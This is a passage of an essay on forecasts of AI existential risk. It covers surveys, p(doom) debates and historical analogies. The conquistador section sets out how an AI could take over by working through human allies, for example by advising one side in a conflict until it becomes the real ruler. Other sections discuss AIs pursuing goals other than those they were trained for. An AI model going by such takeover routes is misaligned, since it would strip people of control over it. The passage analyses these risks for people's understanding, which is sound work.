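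Selection matters more in smaller samples. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey that recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Its participants were mostly junior, expected powerful AI fairly soon and thought the risk of catastrophe was high.

### A panel that forecasts benefits as well as harms

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. About once a month, the experts answer new questions alongside members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions).

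In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But 68% of the experts also expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Two later rounds asked about particular harms and benefits. Panelists considered one world in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and its companion on benefits, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

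| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 years now) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 ($21 billion in 2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |

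The expert panel forecasts large benefits, but smaller ones than Amodei hopes for. He imagines a doubled lifespan and growth of 20% a year in developing countries, while the median expert expects growth there to stay near 6% in 2050 even if AI advances rapidly. Advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in that scenario, more than double their recent rate. The panel expects people's satisfaction with their lives to hardly change in either scenario.

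Taken at face value, these figures don't show whether rapid progress is worth its risks. In a world of 10 billion people, an extra 8 percentage points of risk means at least 80 million deaths on average, or 3.2 billion years of life lost if each victim loses 40 years. Ten more years of life for 400 million Americans would add 4 billion years. But the first total leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe kills everyone and prevents all future generations, and the second leaves out longer lives in other countries.

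The panel has had problems with wording too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that one question asked what share of panelists would eventually say that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of most panelists choosing it would be zero. The institute later corrected its description.

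### Why argument changes so few minds

In 2022 the same institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the tournament ran from June to October. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. They could win rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

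The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The reported risk can differ about eightfold depending on which group is quoted. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as near 3%, which is the specialists' figure alone.

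The Forecasting Research Institute studied 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI, and published the results in March 2024. The worried half were specialists and the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters. They spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that might change their minds. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the most useful events they found would be expected to narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

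The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing over that period, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics seem to have doubted mainly that such an outcome would come soon. The 2026 panel suggests that superforecasters aren't complacent about AI in general. They gave a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

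Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then compared optimists with pessimists. For existential risk, they compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes and effects, such as whether good AIs could contain a bad one. Another 26% concerned predictions, 19% present facts and 11% values.

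For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how gradually it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. These are empirical questions, so evidence could in principle settle them, even though months of discussion did not. One limitation of the study is that podcast guests are usually well-known people with strong opinions, and researchers who are unsure may disagree in other ways.

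People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in the discussion afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

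Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their 50% therefore isn't comparable to the researchers' 5%, which allowed for the possibility that someone would intervene.

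### Asking the machines

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the broad extinction question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

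The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the human surveys. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train them to give moderate answers to controversial questions, which may bring their numbers closer together.

Agreement among people or models is strong evidence only when their errors are independent. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. If the correlation is 0.9, the average of 241 models is barely more reliable than a single model. Specialists who have read the same books and work in the same offices may also share the same mistakes.

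More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They might assess the danger more accurately, or they might reflect more of what worried authors have written. Kauk suggests testing models whose training data contains no published estimates.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The post attracted a lot of attention and several attacks on the practice of giving such numbers.

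Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She relies partly on an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who think these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can count past cases, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a civilisation. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that forecasters judge the risk of extinction better than anyone else.

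They object to assigning probabilities to an event that nobody can compare with past cases. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan is a co-author of the expert panel's first report. They want governments to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) raises a different worry. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including to get attention, and that AI companies have been getting plenty of it. He also doubts that a good number would help much. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have left out what the company most needed to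 know. Similarly, a government can't learn from a p(doom) of 10% whether to worry about rogue agents, engineered viruses or a coup.

Supporters of these estimates reply that an unknown probability isn't necessarily low. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.1% either, and a government that ignores the danger is acting as though the probability were small. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is to choose policies that make sense even if the risk is negligible, but it seems just as reasonable to require that policies make sense if the risk is high. Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies probably meets both requirements. A permanent worldwide ban would not make sense if the risk were negligible, nor would an unrestricted race if the risk were high.

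This is a good answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as reassurance. But an unknown probability isn't necessarily high, and people can imagine many disasters whose odds nobody can calculate. To show that AI deserves more attention than the rest, its critics need arguments about how AI works, which surveys don't provide. The surveys do refute the claim that only a few eccentrics are worried. As AI Impacts argues, that alone is a reason to investigate the danger, even if the exact figures are poor.

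Exact figures matter more when a rule depends on them. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study of AI catastrophes by its researchers and colleagues at MIT. Experts rated each risk anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasons in between. IDM, reporting on the study, notes that many official frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If the risk is constant, that is equivalent to 19% over ten years. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" "within the next decade" could be above or below that threshold. Careless repetition makes the comparison harder, as when Shendruk herself restates his time frame as "by 2030".

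### The missing track record

Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 30% of the days when they predict a 30% chance. Nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way, because nobody would survive to record it. Years of survival provide little evidence either. Suppose one forecaster says the risk is 1% a year and another says 0.1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 45% chance of being right.

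Predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check, and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on AI benchmarks have also outpaced most of the newer panel's near-term forecasts. In late 2025 the median panelist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Alexander's open letter to Pinker, an OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, by October 2026.

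People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate its effects. The median expert puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those are the only two cases, the overall risk is 3.6% when rapid progress has a 20% chance and 6.8% when it has a 60% chance. The expected benefits would rise as well. However, a poor record of forecasting AI's results in mathematics contests doesn't show whether the 2% and the 10% are too high or too low.

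Smaller disasters offer another partial test. Harford describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems predict harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI causing the largest of these by 2050 below 5%. Within a few years, people will see whether the systems were right about the smaller harms. Yudkowsky would object that someone could predict every accident correctly and still be wrong about the first AI that people can't stop.

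## Arguments from history and analogy

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against a record, so many people argue from cases that seem similar. Pessimists compare AI's arrival to that of Spanish soldiers in Mexico, while optimists compare AI to steam engines and airliners. In *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". A reader replied that the metaphors make the case less persuasive but no less relevant.

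### When an analogy is evidence

Quintin Pope describes a useless analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Engineers who want to build reliable cars hear that another company's cars sometimes explode. They investigate and find that insane space clowns run the company and have been using landmines as hubcaps. The engineers can learn almost nothing from this, because they weren't going to use landmines.

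An analogy is evidence only if the cause of the outcome in the old case is also present in the new one and works the same way there. Pope explains this with probabilities in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Pope's essay. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful new minds generally escape their makers' control, and then learns of a case where this happened. If the case was 90% likely given such a tendency and 10% likely without it, their estimate should rise to 69%. If the case was 90% likely either way, because of some local cause like the landmines, their estimate should stay at 20%.

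Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. He also thinks the exploding cars would be informative, because a leading carmaker using landmines as hubcaps would be a reason to trust companies less. He would be right about a company run by people, since human carelessness could cause accidents elsewhere too. Anyone who draws an analogy has to name the cause the two cases share and defend it, but the cases can differ in other details.

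### Humans and other species

Humans took over the planet from animals that were stronger and faster, and wild mammals now make up about 4% of the total weight of mammals. People did this mostly because they wanted the land, not because they hated the animals. Pessimists conclude that AI more intelligent than humans could do the same to us.

Grace doubts that individual intelligence gave humans their power. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to discoveries that people shared and accumulated over many generations. Alexander points out in his letter to Pinker that some species are more intelligent than others, perhaps mainly because they have more neurons. But chimpanzees are in danger of extinction and mice are not, even though chimpanzees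 are much cleverer.

If Grace is right, a machine slightly cleverer than a person wouldn't be very powerful alone. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and one more genius wouldn't have made it quick. This argument is less reassuring if there are millions of AIs. They can read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and working together. However, a person's power also depends on money, legal rights and position, which people could refuse to give to AI.

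The main difference from AI is that apes didn't build humans, train them or test them before release. Other species have also had mixed outcomes under humans. Fewer than 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500, although human hunters probably helped to wipe out mammoths and many other large animals much earlier. The analogy shows that a far more capable group can take most of another's resources without any malice. It gives more support to the fear that humans will lose control than to the fear that they will all die.

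### Evolution and contraception

Pessimists draw two lessons from human evolution. The first is that an AI may not adopt the goals it is trained for, just as evolution favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. The second is that abilities can shoot up after growing slowly for a very long time, as human abilities did. Soares expects AI to make a similar "sharp left turn", in which it suddenly becomes much more general and earlier alignment methods stop working.

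Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to a peculiarity of evolution. Most animals pass on only their genes, so what they learn is lost when they die. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no such loss of learning to fix, because they don't train a model for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the next model's design.

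Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly once it does AI research or gathers its own training data. But he expects a less abrupt jump and thinks researchers can study both processes on current systems before they become dangerous.

He has a similar reply about contraception. Evolution shaped the genes that build a brain, but each brain learns from its own surroundings. A hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are therefore more like two models trained on different data than like one trained model in a new situation. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the model itself and choose its training data.

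Mowshowitz answers by imagining that humans had turned out to care deeply about leaving as many descendants as possible. People would surely have found that reassuring about AI, so it must be at least slightly worrying that humans turned out otherwise. His logic is sound, but the effect may be tiny. If someone was already 99% sure that evolution would produce creatures with other goals, seeing that it did can raise their estimate of the chance that AI goes badly from 20% to 20.2% at most. Pope is roughly that sure, since he considers the world Mowshowitz imagines almost impossible.

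Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that fully understands what it was selected for but wants something else. But it can't show how often AI training will do the same, and experiments on trained models are better evidence about that.

### Dogs and children

An AI developer resembles a dog breeder more than natural selection, because both have an aim and can change course. Selective breeding can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with farmed foxes in which only the tamest could breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, and by the twentieth 35% were.

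Breeders also get traits they never wanted, as when they chose pugs for their flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. More importantly, no fox was clever enough to fake tameness so that it could breed, and a badly behaved dog can't resist its owner for long. An optimist who accepts Pope's argument against the evolution analogy can't rely much on the dog analogy either, because breeders also select genes, and each animal's brain then learns on its own.

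Pope thinks human learning within a single lifetime is a much better model of AI training. Brains and artificial neural networks differ in many ways, but he thinks they share some building blocks that do similar jobs. Parents don't understand how a child's brain works, but most children become reasonably decent adults. This is some evidence that a mind can learn good values from examples and correction even when nobody can inspect it.

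But children inherit a capacity for sympathy and a desire to be liked, while AI lacks both unless it picks them up from human writing. Studies of adopted children suggest that the home someone grows up in has little effect on their adult personality, so parenting may matter less than the analogy assumes. Children also spend years too weak to do much harm, then live among people about as powerful as themselves. Many who grew up to be dictators behaved appallingly when nobody could stop them.

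If the comparison with brains is good enough to justify hope about AI's values, it is also a reason to expect AI's abilities to grow a great deal. Pope notes that people learn from far less data than GPT-4 needed, which shows that much more efficient ways of learning are possible.

### Conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, uses the European conquests of the sixteenth century to argue that a takeover wouldn't require overwhelmingly better technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and defeated an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although some of his enemies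 had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders won partly because they had better weapons and more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. An AI might likewise work through people, for example by advising one side in a human conflict and gradually becoming that side's real ruler.

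A reader replied that disease was the main cause of the European conquests. Smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and it had killed the emperor and started a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

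Kokotajlo's best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without help from a plague. But Afonso took ports, not whole empires, so the three cases fit the reader's explanation fairly well. He also says the conquistadors had few failures, but some were notable. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he was arguing against a simple model in which an AI that starts with few resources needs godlike technology to win. The conquests refute that model, but they don't show how often small forces win. The cases also differ, because Cortés could eat local food and recruit local soldiers, while an AI would at first depend on human workers.

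### The Industrial Revolution

Machines have replaced much human work, and people have become much richer. Income per person worldwide is more than ten times what it was in 1820, and the share of children who die before age five has fallen from over 40% to about 4%. Machines let each worker produce more, competition made goods cheaper, and factories still needed workers, who eventually won higher wages and the vote. The first part of this explanation applies to AI too, since it should also raise output enormously.

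The gains from industrialisation took a long time to reach most people. In Britain, wages lagged well behind output for several decades, and many handloom weavers never recovered their old incomes. Industrial weapons also helped Europeans conquer other continents, so how a country fared depended greatly on whether it had industrial technology.

The main difference is that people in the Industrial Revolution could always move to work that machines couldn't do. Horses had no such alternative, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because engines could do almost all of their work. If AI can do every job better and more cheaply, humans could be in a similar economic position, though they would still own property and make the laws. Another difference is that steam engines couldn't make their own plans, while advanced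 AI might. The Industrial Revolution is therefore good evidence that technology can make people rich, but weak evidence about whether humans will stay in control of machines that can think.

### Aviation

The chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 around 1970 to about one in 14 million around 2020. Investigators examine the wreckage and recordings after each crash, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, and manufacturers change the design. If AI developers learned from their accidents in the same way, we might expect AI to become very safe too.

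This worked because each crash left almost everyone else alive to learn from it, and because the aircraft didn't hide anything from the investigators. AI failures such as bad medical advice or a rogue agent in a company's network are similar enough for the same methods to help. But airlines had thousands of fatal accidents to learn from, and Yudkowsky's point about having only one try applies to any AI accident that people can't recover from.

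Even in aviation, people sometimes learn too slowly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators let the other 737 MAXs keep flying, and another crashed in March 2019 for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing, an arrangement that has parallels in AI policy. Still, aviation shows that a dangerous technology can become extremely safe when there are independent investigators and the power to stop using it.

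### Predictions of disaster that failed

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. Optimists about AI often cite such failed predictions, and Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. If those earlier fears and fears about AI share a cause, it would have to be something about people, such as a habit of exaggerating new dangers.

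People also ignore real dangers, so a few examples can't show which mistake is more common. A systematic count would be better. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined how often governments had regulated a supposed risk that later turned out to be harmless. According to Irish Environment, they looked at 88 supposed false alarms and found that only four were genuine false alarms: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In about 30 of the other cases, the scientific evidence showed a real risk.

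This is a good reason to doubt the claim that warnings are usually false. It doesn't mean that 95% of warnings are right, since Hansen and Tickner studied only cases that critics had already disputed, and a warning can remain unsettled for years. The cases also concerned health and the environment, where a mistake doesn't cause human extinction.

In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 argues that even some warnings people now laugh at were partly right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses. algon33 still thinks these changes did more good than harm. That is encouraging about ordinary harms, but benefits can't make up for a disaster if nobody survives to enjoy them.

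During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues calculated that it couldn't, and they were right. In 1954, though, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had misunderstood how one of its ingredients would react. The atmosphere didn't catch fire because of the physics of nitrogen, which has no bearing on AI, and nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

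### Counting past technologies

Some people estimate the risk from AI by counting past technologies rather than analyzing causes. Humanity has invented many technologies that transformed the world and none has wiped it out, so perhaps the next one won't either. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns this record into a probability.

Suppose every transformative technology has the same unknown chance *p* of causing extinction, and that at first every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* technologies is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each survival makes low values of *p* more likely. After *n* survivals, averaging over all values of *p*, weighted by their updated probabilities, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next technology causes extinction.

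| What counts as a similar case | Past cases (*n*) | Chance of extinction from the next |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines | 0 | 50% |
| Technologies that might have killed nearly everyone, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses | 2 | 25% |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy, such as writing, steam power and electricity | 24 | 3.8% |
| Important inventions of any kind | 1,000 | 0.1% |

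The answer varies 500-fold depending on what someone chooses to count. The 50% in the first row reflects no evidence, because it is the average of the values that the rule initially treats as equally likely. That initial assumption also affects the 3.8%, which falls to 2% under a common alternative that gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1.

The result also depends on which outcome is counted. Suppose three of the 24 technologies led to a catastrophe for a whole civilisation, as ocean-going ships did when they carried smallpox to the Americas. The general form of the rule is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of past catastrophes and *n* is the number of past technologies, so the chance that the next technology causes a similar catastrophe is 4/26, or about 15%.

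Counting years instead of technologies doesn't help, because the estimate depends heavily on which years are counted. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it happens in the next *m* years. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which implies a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century. Someone who thinks only the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons are comparable would get 55%.

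The rule also assumes that AI is one more draw from the same set. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is like the 24 earlier technologies, and a 30% chance that it differs in kind because it can act on its own and outthink people. If they put the risk at 20% in the second case, their overall estimate is 8.7%. Increasing the number of past cases from 24 to 1,000 would lower this only to 6.1%, because 6 percentage points come from the possibility that the past cases are irrelevant. Assessing that possibility still requires arguments about how AI works.

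### What survivors can observe

Every row of the table is based on a count of zero extinctions, but nobody could have survived to count the extinction of their own species. Likewise, every past prediction of human extinction must have failed, or nobody would be here to assess it.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's survival so far suggests that past technologies were safe. Suppose it is equally likely that each of 20 past technologies had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity or that none of them had any chance. In the first case, humanity would survive all 20 only 12% of the time. Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence should therefore lower the probability of the first case from 50% to 11%. Someone who thinks survival is not evidence, because observers always find that they have survived, would leave it at 50%.

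The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that favours the first view. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the second view reply that if there were enough firing squads, a few prisoners would survive by luck, and each of them would be tempted to draw the same conclusion.

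People can avoid some of this dispute by studying disasters and near misses that leave plenty of witnesses. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Records of such near misses suggest that nuclear weapons have been more dangerous than eighty years without a nuclear war might imply. AI companies could keep similar records of cases in which an AI nearly escaped control, and of what stopped it, so that outsiders could see whether people were preventing these accidents or were just lucky.
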